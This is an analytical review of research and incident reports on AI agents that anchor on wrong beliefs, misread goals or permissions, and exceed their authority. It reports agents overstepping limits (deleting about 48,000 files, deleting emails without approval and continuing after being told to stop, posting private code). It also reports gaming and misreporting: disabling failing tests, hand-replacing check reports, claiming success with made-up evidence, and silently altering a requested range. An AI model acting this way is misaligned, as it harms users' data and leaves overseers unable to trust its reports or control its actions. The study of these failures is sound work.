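In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued without acting on it. For example, one verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

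An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to problems in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or replanning. Four responses removed part of the wrong information, and none removed all of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents fell into the same loop in a different form. Reasoning models behave similarly when they try several approaches based on one wrong reading of the problem.

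These figures need some caution because an AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators. They did compare its choices with existing human labels for 88 runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of them. However, the human labels marked the decisive mistake, which is slightly different from the earliest one.

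The sample also contains only failures, and the finding that no response fully worked follows partly from how the study defined a mistake. If an agent had completely repaired a mistake, it could not have led to the failure, so the annotator would have chosen a different one. This happened in most of the 11 runs where the human label came earlier than Claude's choice. The agents had made a real error at the labelled step and then repaired it.

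Some runs also ended before the agents could use the evidence. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, a content filter blocked the orchestrator and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. The published percentages imply that at least 13 of those runs contained evidence against the mistake.

### Errors that start early and show late

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents. The agents used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run and decided the final labels.

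The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a repository's folder at step 2 before building a website there. The command failed without printing anything, and GPT-5 assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23, when the output of another command showed that the folder wasn't a repository. The early part of this run is a plain mistake rather than anchoring, because the first command also prints nothing when it succeeds, so GPT-5 had little reason to suspect a problem.

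Zhao and colleagues judged that in 57.9% of failures the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it, or acted without a basic check. In 32.8%, it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption.

One agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location and tried to use "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The system couldn't find sudo. The agent took this to mean that it lacked permission, and created the folder inside its home directory instead. It then checked that the folder's access rules were correct, but didn't check the location, which was wrong. The output of that check showed that the folder was in the administrator's home directory, so the agent had been running as administrator all along.

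After the point where an agent no longer recovered, most runs continued for some time:

| Main behaviour after that point | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
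| Giving up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The agents that repaired the wrong problem detected that something was wrong and kept trying different fixes, but they didn't change their diagnosis. Repeating the same approach is a different kind of anchoring, and it wasted fewer steps overall.

Tests don't necessarily expose a wrong diagnosis, because agents often write the tests themselves. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 12 software bugs that none of 19 agents fixed, though each needed a change of at most ten lines. The best agent found the right file for all 12, but for ten it misjudged where or how broadly to change the code, usually by treating a symptom instead of the cause. In one case, a plotting library saved a doubled screen resolution with each figure, so the resolution doubled again every time someone reloaded the file. The agent tried to stop the display code from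 doubling the value, when the right fix was to save the original value. The agents' fixes passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's.

### What a sample of failures leaves out

Suppose 100 agent runs each contain one early mistake. The agents correct it in 60 runs, which then succeed, and keep it in 40, which fail. The correction rate is 60%, but a researcher would measure 0% from the failed runs alone and 100% from the successful runs alone.

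Zhao and colleagues included both successful and failed runs. In 71% of the successful runs, or about 433, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Every failed run contained a decisive error by definition, so roughly 27% of all runs with an error succeeded. This figure understates how often agents correct individual errors, because failed runs can also contain corrected errors.

Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). But 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Part of this difference is probably because successful runs had their whole length to respond, while responses in failed runs were counted only until recovery became impossible, typically around step 12.

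Task difficulty can also distort such comparisons. Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 repair tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. Agents also take more steps on harder tasks, so this difference alone doesn't show that they fail by persisting with a bad idea. Among runs on the same task, successful ones averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

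They also found that agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks. Early reading may prevent wrong diagnoses, but agents with stronger models also tended to read more first, so the stronger model may explain both the extra reading and the better results.

### How often agents recover

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors from successful and failed runs by agents operating desktop programs and websites. Two AI models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the web agent used a different model and its records had no screenshots to confirm a recovery.

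Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Newer models may be better at recovering, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its desktop errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. In one web run, an agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem on the next step and later reopened the site to continue. Unlike this slip, a wrong belief about the task may not show up on the next screen.

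Recovering from only some errors was associated with little benefit. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The 60.0% rate is probably due in part to easier tasks.

An agent may drop a wrong belief quickly without having checked it well. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, tracked agents' apparent beliefs in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The agents soon dropped incorrect beliefs, but they often dropped correct ones too.

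The strongest evidence that agents can revise beliefs comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids in which players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) examined 119 successful runs by recent Claude and GPT models. The models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about a game's rules and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. Human players in successful runs corrected 11 of 15. Neither count includes tentative guesses.

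Selecting successful runs raises the model figure, but perhaps not by much. The researchers chose only successful runs for one of the three systems. For the other two, only 6 of 75 runs failed, so leaving those out would have removed few uncorrected beliefs unless the failed runs had far more of them than the rest. A bigger limitation is that all three systems had a harness, software around the model that helped it store observations or build and test a model of the game. A model without that support may correct itself less often.

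The models also recovered from 728 of 822 failed plans (89%), compared with 76% of wrong beliefs about the rules. The difference could mean that models give up a failed approach more readily than a wrong reading. But a failed plan is also easier to notice, and some wrong beliefs never matter. The other 142 wrong beliefs had no recorded correction, and the models still won those games.

### Carrying on after the evidence says stop

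An agent can also have the evidence, apparently understand it, and still not change what it does. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took software repair tasks that agents could solve and broke the environment, for example by making the source code read-only. Fixed rules marked the step where the agent had seen enough to know it needed outside help.

With barriers that only outside help could remove, agents reached that point in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and in 34.0% of runs they continued until they had used all 80 permitted steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had learned by step 5 that it couldn't edit the source folder or change the folder's permissions. It kept retrying anyway, edited a throwaway copy and disabled the failing test. (Whether an agent may do such things is a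 separate question from whether it has understood the barrier.)

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them when to use it. The share that used up all their steps fell to 6.7%, and the average number of extra calls fell to 17.5. The agents gathered the evidence no sooner than before, so the tool changed what they did with the evidence. Many had probably recognised the barrier but tried to get around it. Continued effort is therefore weak evidence that an agent holds a false belief.

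The tool's effect depended on the model. The two GPT-5.6 models never used up their steps, even without the tool, while the rate at which Kimi K2.5 did so fell by 73 percentage points with it. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. In a separate test, the researchers added a monitor that tracked error messages and prompted Qwen3-Coder-30B to review what it could still do. The model then asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%.

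The tool had a small cost. In ten runs, agents handed over a problem that would have cleared if they had retried.

### Past mistakes in the agent's history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used a simple task to measure how a model's own past errors affect its later steps. The model had a dictionary that matched words to numbers. On each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

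The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so carrying forward a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake. The more errors the history contained, the more new mistakes the model made. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

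Reasoning models are an exception. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may push a model toward the right result instead of the most likely continuation. The setup may also have helped, because it removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an agent keeps its earlier reasoning in context.

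Removing the earlier history reduced the effect for the non-reasoning models. In this task, though, mistakes were only in the text. Deleting an agent's mistakes from its record may not be enough, because they may also have changed a file or a database.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens then. They used tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square and saving it. They froze 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value, edited the record but not the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct:

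| Change to the record | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| The wrong action rewritten as the correct one | 43.7% |
| A neutral note added | 50.6% |
| A note added that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |

The rewritten action and the informative note both contain the correct value, but the rewritten action hurt performance and the note improved it. One likely reason is that the rewritten action makes the square look finished, so the model has no reason to return to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss was on other squares. Most of the note's gain was on the square it named, where it had supplied the answer. The note also came as a user's message and the rewritten action as the agent's own, so the source of the information may matter as well as its truth.

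A second experiment varied the world as well as the record. An agent had just changed a database, and the researchers controlled both whether the change was really there and whether the system's message reported success. The figures are the share of tasks that the next model completed:

| | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Message reports success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Message reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

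Models did better when the message was true, whether it reported success or failure. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the action. In tasks where the action added a database entry, it created the entry again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. For six of the eight models, the benefit of a success message clearly depended on the state of the database.

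Even an accurate system message may not expose a mistake. In the grid tasks, agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished. In 393 of these, the grid held a wrong value that the system had correctly confirmed as saved. The confirmation showed only that the agent had saved the value, not that it was right.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested single edits, not the systems that developers use to summarise or repair long histories, but their results suggest that such a system should keep a record of any mistake whose effects remain. *Beyond Memory* (2026) proposes a related safeguard, in which the agent maintains an explicit description of the current situation and a separate component checks each update against the agent's observations.

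Another option is to restore the agent to an earlier state, but this has the same weakness as restarting a trace after the mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop was at fault, and the restored agent would have followed it again.

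## What if the thing misread is the goal or the permission?

A goal-relevant misreading, in which an agent is wrong about what the user wants or allows, may be harder to correct than other mistakes. If an agent looks for a file in the wrong folder, the command will usually fail and the error message will give it a reason to reconsider. If it deletes old files when the user only wanted a list of them, every command can succeed. Tests don't help if the agent wrote them for the wrong goal. The evidence against the mistake is then mostly in the instruction, which the agent has already misread, or in the user's mind.

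This argument is inferred rather than shown by experiment. If it is right, agents should seldom correct goal-relevant misreadings by themselves, so users have to do it. Records of real use partly fit this prediction, but they also include cases where an agent held a false belief about files and got no error message until the damage was done.

### Misreadings that cause no error

In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave nearly identical written instructions to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each had to add 100 simulated black-hole signals to simulated detector noise and count how many a standard search could recover. A signal counted as detected if its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was above 8. For a second run, Inguglia asked for signals with "SNR in [7, 50]".

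Codex used the range as written. One of its signals came out at 7.97, so it detected 99 of the 100. Claude Code raised the bottom of the range to 8 without reporting the change, and detected all 100. Nothing in its run failed, and its result looked better even though it was less faithful to the instruction. Claude Code may have thought that Inguglia wanted only detectable signals, or it may have understood the range and changed it anyway, so it isn't certain that it misread the instruction. There was also only one such run per agent, which is too few to show how often either would make such a change.

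The same uncertainty affects an example in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which sorts failures by GPT-5 and Claude agents into seven categories. An agent controlling a robot had to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl but chose a bowl of the same colour as the block. The paper lists versions of this failure under two categories. In one, the agent fails to interpret the word "mismatching", and in the other it assumes that the goal is the more common matching task. The block ends up in the same place either way, so the outcome doesn't show whether the agent missed the condition or overrode it.

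Another of their examples is a request to "show churned users", meaning customers who have left. The request didn't define "churned", so the agent counted everyone who hadn't logged in for 30 days, although the company used a different definition. A database query like this can run without an error and return a believable list, so only someone who knows the company's definition would notice the problem.

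### Misread intent in real coding sessions

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20,574 coding-agent sessions across 1,639 software projects. It counts a problem only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its actions. GPT-5.4 picked out possible episodes and then checked them against the conversation, which left 16,118. Two annotators reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

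An episode could have more than one label:

| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or technical situation | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command or similar | 2.87% |

Tang and colleagues define misread intent as acting on a wrong interpretation of the request. In 44.10% of misread-intent episodes, the developer had left an important detail unstated. One developer asked for pagination, wanting numbered pages or something similar to click through, but the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The agent's guess was reasonable, and it may have had no evidence against that guess until the developer objected, so a misreading like this is not necessarily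 anchoring.

Misread intent accompanied 39.29% of the episodes in which the agent went beyond the request. For example, some agents took a question about the code as permission to change it. Episodes with both problems made up about 4% of all episodes and 15% of those with misread intent, so most misreadings did not lead the agent to exceed the request. In the other 61% of overreach episodes, the judges recorded no misreading, and the agent may have understood the request and done extra work anyway.

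Tang and colleagues could see a problem being resolved in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in another 5.52% the developer took over. The agent corrected itself in just 2.99%. For malformed commands and similar errors, which often produce an immediate error message, the self-correction rate was 20.21%. (This must also be a share of the resolved episodes, because a fifth of all such errors would be about 93 episodes, and the study found only about 45 self-corrections of any kind.)

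The difference is what the argument predicts, since agents more often corrected themselves when the computer reported a problem. But Tang and colleagues don't give a separate self-correction rate for misread intent, and a malformed command is easier to fix than a misunderstanding, even when the agent is aware of both. The study also included only episodes in which the developer objected, so it leaves out mistakes that agents fixed before anyone objected and exaggerates the developers' share of the corrections. This probably hides more self-corrections of bad commands than of misreadings, so the real difference could be larger than the published one.

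### When requirements arrive one at a time

Developers often add requirements as they go, which gives an agent many chances to guess wrongly. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested this by giving models the same information either in one message or in pieces over several. Performance fell by roughly 30% when the information came in pieces, according to the summary in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). The models tended to guess at missing requirements early and keep relying on those guesses after the real requirements arrived.

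Models newer than those in the original study still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on 627 instructions with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. How much performance dropped depended on both the model and the task. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, or about a third, the model did clearly worse when the instruction came in pieces. Some of these will be chance differences between two runs.

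They then tested whether the models' own earlier replies were responsible. In the finished conversations, they kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. If early guesses were the main problem, this should have helped a lot. On average, scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample the gain was 0.069, and it was almost the same when the replacement text was as long as the original, so the shorter history didn't cause the gain.

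A small average can hide larger effects, because deleting the replies removes useful work along with the bad guesses. Li and colleagues therefore chose 237 conversations with a clear drop and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result, although most individual replacements changed nothing. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some conversations could have improved by luck. As a control, they reran conversations with Qwen3-14B without editing them, and found that the edits helped more than luck alone would explain. So particular early replies can do harm, but in most conversations a model's earlier text doesn't seem to make its results worse.

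*Intent Mismatch* offers an explanation that also depends on how the model interprets the replies. The simulated users never correct a wrong assumption. They supply the next piece of information, and the model often treats this as confirmation that it has understood the request. If so, the missing error message does matter, because the model can't distinguish a user who hasn't noticed the mistake from one who agrees with its interpretation.

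*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can close most of the performance gap between receiving information gradually and receiving it all at once. The model is trained on its own behaviour in the all-at-once case, and also to hold back its answer while information is still arriving. The tests covered five models but only about 100 instructions per task.

### How often agents exceed their authority

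Agents can harm users by misreading what an instruction permits. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authorisation and expanded them into 286 simulated tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and particular actions the user has not authorised. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three kinds of agent software and at two levels of reasoning effort.

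The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to overstep. Two of them involve unclear instructions, where the scope is vague or a phrase has two plausible meanings. Others involve no ambiguity, such as a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Some tasks contain malicious instructions to do something else. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for each kind of pressure, so it is unknown how much of the overstepping was due to misreading.

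Even separate rates would show only what the instruction was like, not how the agent understood it. In one task, the user lets the agent consult an online forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply containing the user's private code. It may have thought that consulting a forum includes posting on it, or it may never have considered whether it had permission.

Sometimes people would also disagree about the limit. In another task, a performer asks the AI agent to send some show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent adds the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human annotator thought this went beyond the request, while the AI judge treated the additions as useful context.

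Overall, agents overstepped almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort (19.3%). The rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. More reasoning may have made little overall difference because agents used it to do the task rather than reread the permission, but the study didn't examine what the reasoning was about.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a related benchmark, has agents work with company records and lets them look up whether a policy allows an action. This separates agents that act before checking from agents that check and then decide wrongly. In cases where agents lacked permission and had gathered enough evidence before acting, the four strongest systems decided correctly 97–100% of the time, compared with 55–60% for the two Doubao-Seed models. So the strongest systems overstepped mostly by acting too early,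 while the Doubao models often had the evidence and still decided wrongly. However, the agents chose how much evidence to gather, and those that gathered enough may have been more careful in general or had easier cases.

Anchoring on a permission is easiest to recognise when the permission changes, because the agent's original reading was right and should later have been revised. *CoSec* (2026) classifies 795 failures that followed such a change. In 29.9% of them, the agent carried on with earlier work as though nothing had changed, and in 19.4% it kept using a permission it no longer had. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents adjust correctly. An agent may also have failed to notice the change rather than held on to its earlier reading.

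### Were the reported incidents misreadings?

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 files from a live project. Cross (2026) writes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the developer had told it to modify only a copy and not to touch the original. The agent may not have misunderstood its permission, although it looks that way at first.

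*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account. The developer wanted the agent to refresh a copy of the project. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and, in 103 seconds, deleted 48,218 files there and 7,332 from the old copy.

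On this account, the agent knew which files it was allowed to delete but not which files its script would reach. It either had a false belief about the file system or didn't think about junctions at all, rather than misreading the goal. The reports don't suggest that the agent ignored evidence against the belief, so the case isn't clearly anchoring either.

The incident also shows a weakness in the argument about error messages. The script ran to the end without stopping, even though a false belief about files should be easy to notice, and the agent told the developer that it had broken something only afterwards. Catching a mistake in time depends on whether it produces a visible sign before the damage is done, and a mistake about the world can fail to produce one, just as a mistake about the goal can. The details come from the developer's own analysis in a Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not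 let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the post has since been deleted, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number of files.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting emails without approval, probably because it had lost an instruction rather than misread it. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it to wait for approval before doing anything. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, recounts that the same routine had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. The software probably shortened the record to fit the larger inbox into the model's context, and dropped the rule about waiting.

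This doesn't explain everything, because the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop. It may have received the message too late, or received it in time and carried on. When Yue later asked about the rule, the agent said it remembered the rule and had violated it. But Yue's question restated the rule, so the reply is weak evidence that the rule was in the agent's context when it deleted the emails.

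The cause of some incidents is unknown. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted a current syllabus and a year of other notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent's apology, in which it blames its own carelessness, but a model can write a plausible apology without access to what went wrong. Cross lists a misread instruction, a software bug and overly broad permissions as possible causes, and public information doesn't rule out any of them.

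### Does the behaviour stop when the instruction is clear?

An agent that oversteps may have misread its instructions, or it may pursue a goal across many situations, such as finishing the task whatever the limits. Clarifying the instructions should help distinguish these explanations. If the agent deleted emails because it thought it had permission, it should stop once it knows that it doesn't. If it puts finishing the task above the user's limits, it should tend to overstep even when the limits are clear, and in other tasks with different wording.

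Neither result would be conclusive. An agent with a goal of its own might obey a clear prohibition because it expects someone to check, then go back to its old behaviour elsewhere. An agent without such a goal might continue after a clarification because it is anchored on its first reading. The experiments with instructions in pieces show that this is a real possibility, since the model does worse than it would with a single complete message, even though it has the same information by the last message. So ignoring a late correction is poor evidence that an agent has a goal of its own. It is better to make the instruction clear before the agent starts, and to measure anchoring by comparing the results of early and late clarification.

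A few studies come close to this test. In an example from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), an agent could send some of its jobs to an external service. With permission to use one account, it made nine requests and did a later job locally, although this lowered its score for the work from 1.000 to 0.708. With permission to use a second account as well, it made 17. The task was otherwise the same, so in this example the agent's behaviour followed the permission.

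Another example from the same paper looks less like a misreading. An agent had to repair software components and run automatic checks, and the rules required the checks themselves to produce the reports. After training on the task, the agent made all the repairs and ran the checks, but then replaced the passing reports by hand. The original model made the same repairs without breaking the rule. Replacing the reports didn't get any more of the work done, so the trained agent had probably learned a habit in training. Testing it with the rule in plainer words would show whether it had also misunderstood the rule.

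*MasDrift* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked a team of agents to audit support tickets for exposed personal data and to draft the findings for review before notifying anyone outside the team. The chief agent passed this limit on to two supervisors. One of them left it out when delegating to two workers, and both workers sent the record. The other supervisor still had the limit and stopped at the draft. This difference is consistent with a lost instruction, and nothing in it suggests that the agents would have sent the notice regardless. But this is one run, and the agents also had different roles.

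Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has more data, because its agents could ask a simulated user who would state the real intention and refuse anything outside it. Agents that asked before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This comparison understates the association, because in 214 of the 313 overstepping runs that included a question, the agent asked only after overstepping, when the answer could no longer prevent it. The published counts imply that agents asked while still within their limits in 2,034 runs and later overstepped in 99 of them, or about 5%.

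This fits the idea that many oversteps come from misreadings that a clear answer can prevent. But the agents chose when to ask, and a model that asks may already be more cautious. Some questions were probably about other matters, and some will have come near the end of a run, when little was left to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association.

The coding sessions suggest that clarification has limits. The most common problem was that agents violated an explicit constraint, and some did so again after several objections. The judges attributed 73.68% of these episodes to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. Because this is a residual category, it could include both agents that understood the constraint and overrode it and agents that lost track of it, and a clearer instruction would not obviously have helped in either case.

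To test this properly, researchers would take agents that have misread a goal or permission, clarify the instruction for a random half of them, and record how many change course. They would then give the same agents a new task with a similar temptation and no reminder. No study appears to have done this. Until one does, we can't tell from a single run in which an agent oversteps whether it misunderstood the user or was pursuing something else.
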